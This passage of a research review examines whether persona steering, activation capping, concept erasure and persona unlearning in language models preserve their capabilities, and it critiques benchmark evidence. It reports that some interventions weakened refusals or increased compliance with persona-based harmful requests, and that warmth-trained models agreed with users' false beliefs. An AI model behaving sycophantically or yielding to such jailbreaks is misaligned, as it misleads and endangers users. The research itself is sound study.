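The same models changed a great deal in other ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, raising the hallucination vector's strength from 0 to 3 cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 72.3% to 4.4%, a change that the MMLU score did not reflect. The judged level of hallucination was still 77.3%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened the model's refusals, and the vector may have mostly prevented this. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, but a change this large is unlikely to be noise.

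*Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports scores for Llama-3-8B when it is steered while answering. Without steering, the model got 69.3% on questions from 11 MMLU subjects and 84% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table gives the changes from these scores, in percentage points, at a steering strength of 4, the lowest the paper used across its models.

| Trait | MMLU, trait strengthened | MMLU, trait weakened | ARC, trait strengthened | ARC, trait weakened |
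|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.45 | −2.21 | −2 | −6 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.84 | −0.92 | −4 | 0 |
| Extraversion | −1.84 | −0.92 | −6 | −2 |
| Agreeableness | −0.92 | +0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuroticism | −1.84 | 0.00 | +2 | −4 |

The paper concludes that steering preserves the model's knowledge and reasoning. The MMLU changes are small, but the ARC scores are harder to interpret. All eleven, including the unsteered one, are multiples of 2%, as they would be on a test of 50 questions, although the paper reports 500. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score of 84% is about 1.6 points, and a loss of six points would probably be real. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, and the same loss would amount to three questions.

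### Written answers and reasoning

A persona has little room to show in an answer chosen from four options. For *Persona Matters*, researchers at Stockholm University steered models toward and away from each of seven traits, at a strength of 2, and had them write short answers to ten school questions in science and English. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 0 to 1.

Steering towards the traits shifted the average mark by 0.172 in Qwen3-4B but by 0.021 in Qwen3-32B, where none of the changes was statistically significant. The largest losses were 0.420 for humour in Qwen3-4B, 0.063 for hallucination in Qwen3-32B and 0.443 for evil in gpt-oss-20b. Marks fell more in English than in science. In Qwen3-4B, the average change was 0.261 for English questions and 0.070 for science, perhaps because an essay leaves more choice about which evidence to use and how to argue from it.

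The persona itself may explain some of this loss, since a comedian or a villain could well write a worse school essay. But steering Qwen3-4B towards the opposite traits, including "serious" and "factual", also lowered the marks. The failures included invented evidence, contradictions and fragments of planning text, so the vectors seem to have damaged the answers as well as changing their style.

The researchers also used steered models to mark 4,500 generated answers. Models steered towards evil or rudeness marked more harshly, and those steered towards goodness or optimism marked more leniently. Steering changed the average mark by at most 0.030 in the Qwen models, but steering gpt-oss-20b away from evil raised its average mark by 0.233, from 0.525 to 0.758.

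The average mark can shift without the model becoming worse at marking. A marker who takes a tenth off every answer still ranks the answers correctly, and the shifts here were similar whichever simulated pupil had written the answer. To find out whether the models had become worse at marking, one would have to compare their marks with human markers' marks on the same answers.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, argue that steering changes a model's traits more easily than its knowledge. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20, and a judge model scored from 0 to 100 how well the answers expressed each behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, slightly higher than the 87.9 for describing the trait in the prompt. Steering scored lower than prompting for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 vs. 89.1) and stock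 characters such as pirates (67.1 vs. 88.7). Bas and Novak attribute this to these roles requiring specific knowledge, which adding a vector can't supply.

The scores fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because the judge scored how well the answers suited the role, not whether the model knew about Curie's life. The same paper reports that stock characters reach higher peak scores than personality traits when the steering strength is well chosen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering can't produce them.

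Steered answers were much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones in this experiment. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. The steering averages seem to include strengths at which the text had collapsed, so they probably overstate the harm from moderate steering.

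A persona vector can also raise a score. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, extracted vectors for eight styles of reasoning, such as a planner, a verifier and an arbiter who commits to an answer. They worked out which styles, in which paragraph of a solution, went with right or wrong answers, and steered each model accordingly on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

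| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 44.4% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 53.0% | 38.5% |

Phi-4 could have lost 14.5 points without losing knowledge, because a model that stops reasoning too early will do worse on hard questions, however much it knows. In one example, steering the DeepSeek model towards the arbiter made it settle on a solution and stop reasoning.

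Changes in how much a model explains are also the most common side effect Ong and colleagues found. Steering one of their 67 behaviours significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which models either took more initiative and explained more, or became terser.

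Ong and colleagues used only text from the unsteered model to predict whether steering would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and they were right for 68–78% of the large side effects they flagged. These effects are changes in a judge's ratings of behaviour, not in test scores. But a model that becomes terser may score worse on arithmetic because it writes out less of its working, even though it could still do the sums if it wrote the working out.

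### Activation capping

Ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues tried a more selective method, activation capping, which sets a minimum for how far an activation lies along the Assistant Axis:

h′ = h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 4. An activation 6 units along the axis stays as it is, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. For an activation only 1 unit along it, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of v and brings the activation up to 4.

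Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values they measured when the models answered as themselves or in other roles, which was close to the default Assistant's average. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the later half of the network. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%.

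They tested capabilities on 541 instruction-following problems, 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems and 171 emotional intelligence problems. Capping did not lower performance overall, and some settings raised it slightly. However, the researchers chose the layers and τ by comparing these same scores across many combinations, so the chosen setting would probably score a little lower on new questions.

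Capping also keeps the model in the persona it already has. Technical questions and bounded tasks already tend to keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis, so capping probably changes little while the model solves an exam problem. The result is good evidence that a developer can limit drift without losing much ability, but it doesn't show that a model could take on a different persona and keep its mathematical ability.

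### Does rotation cost less than addition?

Adding a vector to an activation turns the activation towards the vector and usually changes its length. Some researchers suspect that the change in length causes part of the damage to the model's capabilities, so they rotate the activation instead.

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) choose a plane that contains the direction they want to steer along. They rotate the part of the activation that lies in this plane to a chosen angle, keeping its length and the rest of the activation unchanged. Their adaptive variant rotates only activations that already point towards the feature.

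They tested the adaptive variant mainly on refusal, with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On six benchmarks cut down to 100 questions each, most models scored about as well as before at every angle. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse on all six between 160 and 280 degrees. With so few questions, a loss of a few points in the other models would be hard to detect.

Rotation may also do little harm to the model's capabilities because it can move an activation only a limited distance. If an activation has a length of 10 but its projection onto the plane of rotation has a length of 2, rotation can move it by at most 4, to the opposite side of the circle, whereas adding a vector can move it any distance. But Vu and Nguyen rotated the activations at every layer, so many small changes could add up.

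A fair comparison would give both methods the same final angle. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) did this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, steering seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters along directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Their rotation turns the whole activation towards the steering direction, not just the part in a fixed plane.

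Unlike addition, rotating an activation toward the steering direction shrinks the part that represents everything else. Suppose an activation has length 10 and is at right angles to the steering direction. Adding 10 units of the direction keeps the original 10 units and produces an activation of length 14.1 at an angle of 45 degrees. Rotating the original activation to the same angle keeps its length at 10, with 7.1 units along the direction and only 7.1 left for everything else it represents.

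With strong steering, rotation raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text) much more than addition did, and it lowered accuracy more on 300 MMLU questions. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction and then made them 20% longer, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8, while the effect on the steered concept hardly changed. They suggest that keeping the length fixed leaves too little room for other information.

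So rotation does not preserve capabilities better than other ways of reaching the same angle, at least when the angle is large. Confining the rotation to a plane may still help, because this does not weaken the rest of the activation. Both papers cover refusal, emotion and simple properties of text, so the comparison may differ for whole personas.

### Training a persona into the weights

A developer can also change a persona by training. One method that takes little compute is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Ten adapters were trained for Llama 3.1 8B, one to strengthen and one to weaken each Big Five trait, and each changed its target trait more than the other four. Used one at a time, they had little or no effect on scores for MMLU, school mathematics and a test of common misconceptions.

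The loss in capability grows with the strength of the adapters. When researchers combined five of them, one for each trait, MMLU scores mostly held up when their strengths totaled about 2 or less, where 1 is the full strength of a single adapter. Above that, losses became much more likely, though larger models seemed to lose less.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five models to give warmer answers. On tasks involving facts, conspiracy theories and medical advice, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. They still did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks.

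Both experiments found standard scores largely intact, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Ibrahim and colleagues found the extra errors by also testing conversations in which the user had feelings or mistaken opinions, whereas ordinary exam questions don't involve a user the model might try to please. The experiments also changed different traits. Warmth bears directly on whether to contradict someone, while openness or extraversion may have little to do with it.

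A model trained to be warm may confirm a user's false belief even when it could give the right answer. In that case, the training has changed how the model uses its knowledge but left its capability intact. One could check by asking the same model the same question without the user's opinion. If the model still gets it wrong, politeness doesn't fully explain the error. The error is equally harmful in both cases to someone who relies on the answer.

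The personality adapters also changed this kind of behaviour. Weakening agreeableness made Llama comply with harmful requests more often. Strengthening it changed how often the model apologised to users who had wrongly corrected it, but a control adapter trained to leave all five traits alone had almost as large an effect. Some effects of persona training therefore come from the training procedure rather than the persona.

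### What an average score can hide

An average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide a serious loss in one of them. If a persona vector lowered a model's mathematics score by 20 points and left its other scores unchanged, and mathematics made up 5% of the exam, the overall score would fall by one point, which most researchers would call stable. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting scores by subject area for vectors that change how a model weighs the context of a moral choice. In that paper, overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points as the steering became stronger.

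Gains can also cancel losses. If steering turns 50 right answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, the score stays the same even though at least 100 answers have changed. Researchers could detect this by comparing the answers question by question, which would also give a more precise estimate of any overall change.

Multiple-choice exams are a poor measure of how well a model handles long tasks, in which small errors accumulate. Suppose steering lowers the chance of getting each step of a calculation right from 99.8% to 99%. The model's score on a test of single steps would fall by less than one percentage point, but its success rate on a task that requires 50 correct steps in a row would fall from about 90% to about 60%. If steering pulls attention away from the relevant tokens, as Luo and colleagues argue, one would expect the damage to show mainly on long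 tasks.

A score can also exaggerate a loss of capability. Vu and Nguyen found that steered models often solved a mathematics problem but wrote the answer in a format that didn't meet the strict scoring rule. This is likely to matter for personas, since a model answering as a pirate may be less likely to finish with a bare number.

Lu and colleagues' models performed consistently 2–3% worse when run with different software. That drop is about the size of the largest MMLU changes in the personality experiment, so a steered model and its baseline must run on the same software to measure the effect of steering.

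### Would any push of the same size do the damage?

The experiments on persona vectors described above compare a steered model's test scores with those of the unsteered model. This shows whether steering lowers the scores, but a persona vector might lower them simply because it is a large disturbance. To find out whether the persona matters, one would also steer with a different vector of the same length.

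Studies of character have used such controls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered OLMo-3 with random vectors of the same length as their persona vectors, at the same layer. The random vectors hardly changed the traits, while the persona vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, random directions changed the judge's ratings by only about 0.007 points.

These results show that persona vectors affect character specifically. Random vectors may still affect capability, because a model can stay polite and become slightly worse at algebra.

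A random vector is also a fairly weak control, because it is almost at right angles to any particular direction the network uses. A persona vector comes from real activations and probably lies closer to directions along which activations vary a lot, so it could do more damage than a random vector for reasons unrelated to the persona.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a second, fairer control. They took the answers from which they had computed the persona vector, randomly swapped the labels "shows the trait" and "doesn't show it", and computed a new vector of the same length. This vector comes from the same activations but no longer separates the answers that show the trait from those that don't. Like the random vectors, it had almost no effect on the traits.

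Suppose a model scored 70% on MMLU without steering, 66% with a persona vector, 69.5% with a random vector and 67% with a shuffled one. If the random vector were the only control, the persona would seem to account for 3.5 of the 4 points lost. Adding the shuffled vector would suggest that only one point is specific to the persona, and that the other three come from pushing activations in directions in which they normally vary.

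In reasoning, too, the gains and losses from steering a model with a style such as planner or verifier may have little to do with the style itself. When Herrmann and colleagues tried to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct, random directions worked about as well as the directions for their eight reasoning styles.

Steering a trait in both directions is a weaker check, but it needs no extra vectors. If low conscientiousness made a model careless, high conscientiousness should help, or at least do less harm. In the Llama results above, strengthening conscientiousness lowered the MMLU score by 0.84 points and weakening it lowered the score by 0.92. For each of the five traits, the two changes averaged to a loss of between 0.2 and 1.4 points. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, accuracy also fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

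This pattern suggests that much of the small loss comes simply from disturbing the activations, but each of the Llama changes is small enough to be noise. A loss in both directions could also mean that training has made the model perform best in its default persona. A shuffled vector could help distinguish these explanations, because it disturbs the activations just as much but hardly changes the character.

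## Can a persona be erased and the capability left intact?

Erasing a persona is a stricter test of separation than steering it, because steering leaves the difference between personas in the activations. If a model lost every trace of a persona and still did mathematics as well as before, its mathematical ability could not depend on the persona, but it is hard to show that every trace is gone.

### Removal by adversarial training

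Language researchers ran into this problem the same year Chou and colleagues trained their speech encoder against a speaker classifier. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to classify tweets as positive or negative. Each tweet also had a label for African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a proxy for the author's race. They trained the network's encoder against an adversary trained to predict this label.

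After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same encodings. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. On a second task, the figure was 63.1%.

The adversary had removed part of the information, since a classifier reached 64.5% on the sentiment encodings when no adversary was used. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and up to five adversaries at once also left some of the information behind. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%, so the encoder lost some of its ability at the task even though the erasure was incomplete.

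### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the adversary with a series of projections, a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For an attribute with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations. Its weights are a direction, w.
2. Remove whatever lies along w by multiplying every activation by P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖², where I is the matrix that changes nothing.
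3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until none does better than always naming the most common value.

Each round is guaranteed to disable only the classifier it is based on. Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that the directions from successive rounds are at right angles, so the whole procedure is equivalent to one projection that removes exactly those directions. Another linear classifier might still work, and the procedure checks for this only on the data at hand.

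In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. An RBF classifier, which judges a vector by its distance from labelled examples, did no better than chance, which is another reason to test with several kinds of classifier.

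Erasure also harms task performance more when the attribute and the task are related. Ravfogel and colleagues erased dialect from a network that classified the sentiment of tweets. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated in the data, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets were in one dialect and 80% of the negative ones in the other, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

Some of that loss came from removing a shortcut, since guessing sentiment from dialect alone would be right 80% of the time. But 67% is also well below the 75% from the balanced data, so either the erasure removed some real information about sentiment, or the network had learned less of it because dialect made the task easy. Similarly, erasing a persona that always appears with careless answers could also change how carefully the model works.

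### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that linear erasure succeeds if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute. Success means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss function, such as the one most classifiers minimise in training. The condition holds because a linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so two personas with the same average activation get the same average score.

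Many erasures meet this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, Q keeps only the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

With two personas, the persona vector is the difference between their average activations. LEACE changes only the component of an activation along this vector, replacing it with the value that linear regression would predict from the rest of the activation.

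Suppose the overall average activation is zero and the persona vector points along the first of two axes. Suppose also that, whatever the persona, activations one unit higher on the second axis tend to be half a unit higher on the first. Ordinary erasure turns the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4), while LEACE turns it into (2, 4). Both methods make the personas' averages equal, but LEACE moves this activation by one unit instead of three.

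One well-chosen projection can therefore replace many rounds of INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that removing the difference between averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and disturbed other relations between words less. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

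But even the smallest change that erases a concept can do serious damage if the model uses that concept. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured how many bits the model needed to encode each byte of text. The figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method, which makes larger changes, raised it to 3.24. Researchers using only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

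### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns averages over all the data, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes from hiding an attribute within each class of the task. Suppose a pirate persona scores +1 along some direction on arithmetic problems and −1 on poems, and a plain assistant scores the reverse. With equal numbers of problems and poems, both personas average zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet a probe applied only to the arithmetic problems can identify the persona every time. To show that arithmetic doesn't depend on the persona, researchers would have to erase the persona within the arithmetic problems.

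Data from a new source can also differ from the data used to fit the eraser, as it did when LEACE was applied to HuBERT's representations of new speakers.

LEACE doesn't protect any particular skill either, because a small change may alter something the skill needs. To protect a skill, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds the condition that the erasing matrix P must satisfy PΣ = Σ, where Σ is the covariance between the activations and a label for the task. This could preserve information about a label such as the operation an arithmetic problem calls for, but a whole capability has no such label.

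### PaSS: erasing and rescaling a persona

The most direct use of INLP on personas is PaSS, which Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, tested on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model 350 competition mathematics problems, once with a neutral instruction and once with a persona, such as "You are an assistant that uses emoji." They averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt and ran INLP until a linear probe could no longer tell the two versions apart. The directions it removed form the persona subspace, and what remains is the content. They then rescaled the persona:

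h′ = h_content + β h_persona

A β of 1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 erases the persona part, and a negative value reverses it.

At layer 20, INLP found between 18 and 36 directions per persona. LEACE needs only one direction to hide a two-way distinction from linear probes, so these counts don't show how many dimensions a persona has. The later rounds of INLP may also partly follow chance differences, because Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers and there were only 700 prompts. Still, the extra directions affect behaviour. As Malik and ElSherief rescaled more of the 22 emoji directions in Llama, the average number of emoji per answer rose from 9.5 to 13.5.

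It is unclear how well plain erasure worked, because a β of 0 is the baseline in the paper's tables but erases the persona according to the formula. If the formula applies, erasing the emoji subspace lowered Llama's emoji score only from 0.539 to 0.395, and reversing it lowered the score to 0.185.

### The persona that linear probes miss

Malik and ElSherief also trained new probes on the content part of Llama's activations at layer 20. For the six personas, linear probes were right 49–55% of the time (guessing gives 50%), RBF probes 73–79%, and networks with one hidden layer 63–77%. The two subspaces are therefore separate only for linear probes, and Malik and ElSherief acknowledge that the separation isn't exact.

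The model's later layers aren't linear either, so they may be able to use persona information that a linear probe can't find. A model that keeps its mathematical ability after such an erasure may therefore still have the persona available while it calculates.

Stronger erasure methods exist, but they have problems too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the task largely an open problem and warns that non-linear erasers may damage unrelated information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures how much less useful a representation becomes as the erasure gets more thorough. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that linear methods so far have incomplete guarantees and stronger methods have none. It offers a non-linear eraser with guarantees under stated conditions and tests it on attributes such as gender in BERT.

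Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every non-linear attacker from recovering the attribute without doing damage, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

### Did PaSS preserve the content?

Malik and ElSherief tested whether a persona subspace would transfer by applying subspaces from the competition problems to other tasks. A judge model scored the content of the answers from 0 to 1. They compared PaSS with ordinary difference-of-averages steering.

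| Transfer | Method | Change in the range of persona control | Change in content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, to general instructions | PaSS | −77% | −0.006 |
| Emoji, to general instructions | Difference of averages | +38% | −0.034 |
| Chinese, to school mathematics | PaSS | −15% | −0.014 |
| Chinese, to school mathematics | Difference of averages | +100% | −0.128 |

PaSS barely changed the content scores. But in the emoji test, it had also lost most of its control over the persona, and an intervention that barely changes the persona will usually have little effect on anything else. The Chinese result is more encouraging, although the other method doubled its range of control on the new task. A fair comparison would measure how much content each method loses when both change the persona by the same amount.

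The choice of personas also made a good result likely. Malik and ElSherief expected that their personas, which include using emoji and writing in capitals, would not affect mathematical ability, so they extracted the subspaces from mathematics problems. That makes the persona easier to isolate, but the experiment provides little evidence about personas that might affect reasoning, such as an impulsive or careless character.

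Malik and ElSherief also cut the answers off at 150 tokens, roughly 110 English words, which is often too few for a competition problem. In one emoji test, the content score was between 0.24 and 0.30 at every setting. The score was that low even without any intervention, so a real loss of ability could lower it only a little.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence of selective control. They extracted a subspace from the instruction not to use commas, then rescaled it in Llama on 66 tasks that combined this instruction with others. At a β of −2, compliance with the comma rule fell by 44%, while compliance with the other instructions changed by no more than 8%. The tasks worded the comma rule in several ways, so the subspace captured more than one phrasing. However, the score for the main task was less stable, staying within 20%, and avoiding commas is a much narrower behavior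 than a persona.

### Erasure can depend on the form of the answer

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, studied models that simulate people with stated preferences. Telling a model that a user likes risk also changed which colour of phone case it chose for that user. Ren and colleagues looked for a four-dimensional subspace that carried this unwanted effect but was at right angles to the intended effect, and erased that subspace.

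When the models answered on a seven-point scale, erasure removed 56–86% of the unwanted effect and kept 86–99% of the intended one. When they chose between two options, erasing the same subspaces removed only 13–31% of the unwanted effect. Ren and colleagues explain that a rating depends on a fixed direction at the answer token, whereas in a choice the model uses attention to compare two particular options with the persona.

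Blocking a fifth of the attention heads that read the persona during this comparison cut the unwanted effect from 0.328 to 0.096. It also cut the intended effect to about half, because both effects relied on the same attention. These experiments concern preferences rather than skills, but they are a reason to test a model whose persona has been erased on both written solutions and multiple-choice questions before concluding that a skill is independent of the persona.

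### Erasing a persona from the weights

A developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on a projection that users can switch off. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, therefore trained models not to adopt a persona even when explicitly told to. Their method, PACE, compares a prompt that asks for the persona, such as an impolite one, with a prompt that asks for a desirable alternative, such as a respectful one. It then changes the weights to move the first prompt's activation back along the persona vector and make the rest of that activation more like the second prompt's.

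Both parts were necessary. On a scale where 100 means no trace of the persona, training Gemma only to move back along the vector raised the score for sycophancy from 0.2 to 18.3. Using both parts with the same settings raised it to 59.2 and lowered the model's test scores less.

With tuned settings, PACE scored between 75.5 and 100 for the personas in the table below. The table gives each model's average on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, science and following instructions.

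| Model | Before | Sycophantic persona erased | Hallucinating | Impolite | Apathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 | 65.8 | 63.9 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

The average loss is 3.3 points, and the largest is 5.7. At least some of the loss comes from the training method. For sycophancy in Llama, an older method called NPO suppressed the persona almost as completely as PACE, with a score of 99.5, but the loss was only 0.9 points, compared with 2.9 for PACE. Training a model to ignore some instructions might also make it worse at following others, which would lower the average score without affecting the model's knowledge.

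The persona wasn't entirely gone either. When another model rewrote the request up to five times, the score for sycophancy in Llama fell from 99.5 to 75.5, and the score for hallucination from 90.5 to 70.5.

Li and colleagues also show how a damaged model can appear to have lost a persona. Two older methods seemed to remove most of Llama's impoliteness, scoring 73.7 and 75.0, but the judge could assess only 19 and 3 of their 250 answers because the rest were too garbled.

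### Is personality orthogonal to reasoning?

*The Geometry of Persona* makes the strongest claim for separation, that personality directions are largely orthogonal to "reasoning vectors". The claim rests on three results from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters.

In the first, a probe predicted characters' Big Five scores with a mean squared error of 0.0113. The scores run from 0 to 1, so a typical error is about 0.11. Another language model had assigned the target scores from descriptions of the characters, so the probe learned to reproduce that model's ratings. The paper equates the result with about 99% accuracy but gives no baseline. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.11, always predicting the average would do about as well. Even a low error would show only that personality can be read from the representations, and the directions for personality and reasoning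 could still be at any angle to each other.

The second result is a t-SNE plot of 1,000 characters coloured by openness. Such plots are generally weak evidence, and this one includes no measure of reasoning.

The third is a map of how villainous and how coherent the model's text became when steering was applied at different layers and strengths. Moderate steering in the middle layers made the text villainous but left it coherent. Coherent text can still contain wrong arithmetic, though. The paper says that steering causes negligible loss on intelligence benchmarks, but it reports no benchmark scores. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) tested a different method, which isolates a personality by switching off some of the weights, and found losses of at most 1.6% on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.

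The training method can't establish the claim either. It includes a term that penalises overlap between directions:

L_orth = ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The matrix W contains directions for the five personality traits but none for reasoning, so the term only pushes the traits away from each other, such as openness from neuroticism. Because training rewards right angles between these directions, finding them afterwards is not evidence that the original model had them. The paper describes that model as frozen, but the training also changed its last four layers.

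To support the claim, researchers would first have to define the reasoning subspace separately, perhaps using probes that read the intermediate results of a calculation. They could then compare the angle between the reasoning and personality subspaces with the angle expected by chance. For single directions in this model's 896 dimensions, chance would give a cosine of about 0.03.

They would also need to erase the personality subspace and check, with new non-linear probes, that the persona had disappeared from the reasoning problems themselves. Given enough room to write out full solutions, the model should then solve as many problems as before, and erasing the reasoning subspace should leave the persona recognisable. The personas should include some that could plausibly affect reasoning, and the model should be large enough to solve a good share of the problems before any erasure.

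## Does a character who knows less change what the model knows?

Some personas imply a level of competence. A model playing a toddler shouldn't be able to solve a quadratic equation, and one playing a careless accountant should sometimes get the sums wrong. It is unclear whether persona and capability are separate factors for characters like these.

On one view, competence is part of the character. Language models learn by predicting text, and a model predicting what a seven-year-old would write has to predict the child's mistakes too. Switching to that character would change how the model works out its answers, and it might never compute the right ones. On the other view, the persona changes only what the model expresses, like an actor playing a fool who knows the right answer but gives a wrong one.

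*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) summarises two general accounts of personas. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour is better described as role-play than in terms of human mental states. Marks and colleagues argued in 2026 that a model constantly selects whichever persona best fits the context. Neither account settles whether playing a character who knows less changes what the model knows, because the model could be selecting a way of speaking or a way of thinking.

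A prompt doesn't change the weights, so a model told to be a toddler can solve the equation again once the instruction is gone. The two views differ over whether the model still computes the right answer while it is in character. A low test score is compatible with both views. A probe should be able to read the answer from the activations if the model computes it without expressing it, but not if the model never computes it.

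### Toddlers, experts and stereotypes

For *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues added the phrase "If you were a", followed by a character, to each request. They had Vicuna-13B, a small open model, play a gambling game with two slot machines that paid different amounts on average. Characters aged 2 and 4 earned less over ten rounds than those aged 13 and 20, and earnings levelled off after age 20. Younger characters explored more, while older ones relied more on the machine that seemed to pay better, much as psychologists have found in children and adults. On MMLU, characters who were experts in the subject of a question did better than experts in other fields.

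The largest effect came when ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car in character and an image recogniser used the descriptions to identify photographs. The recogniser was right 54.9% of the time with the descriptions of a 20-year-old, and about 4% of the time with those of a 2-year-old. But a model that knew every car should still write useless descriptions when it plays a toddler, so this result is little evidence of what the model knows. The MMLU scores have a similar problem, because the model had to give the answer the character would choose, and a wrong answer could be a good prediction of that.

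*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested 19 personas on 24 sets of questions, with instructions that included matching the persona's "knowledge and abilities". None of the personas, which included "a religious person" and "a physically-disabled person", gave a good reason for a lower score. Yet ChatGPT-3.5 scored on average 33% lower, in relative terms, as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, although it rejected the stereotype when asked about it directly. As a religious person, it did 69% worse on college chemistry than as "a human".

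The errors took two forms. For the physically disabled persona, 58% of them were abstentions, in which the model said that such a person couldn't answer. These are failures of expression, since the model didn't attempt the question. In the rest, it reasoned to a wrong answer without mentioning the persona. Some of these errors would have occurred with any persona, and the others could reflect either deliberate mistakes or worse reasoning. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes had little or no effect. In GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, 42% of the personas lowered the score on at least one set of questions, compared with 80% in ChatGPT-3.5.

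### Characters lower scores more easily than they raise them

A character's level of education seems to affect the accuracy of newer open models only slightly. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using personas that included six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate. Each step up raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, or about 3.5 points from the bottom level to the top. Real people at those levels would differ far more on questions about law or physics. Gupta and colleagues found larger effects, perhaps partly because they told the model to match the persona's abilities, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave each persona a single attribute.

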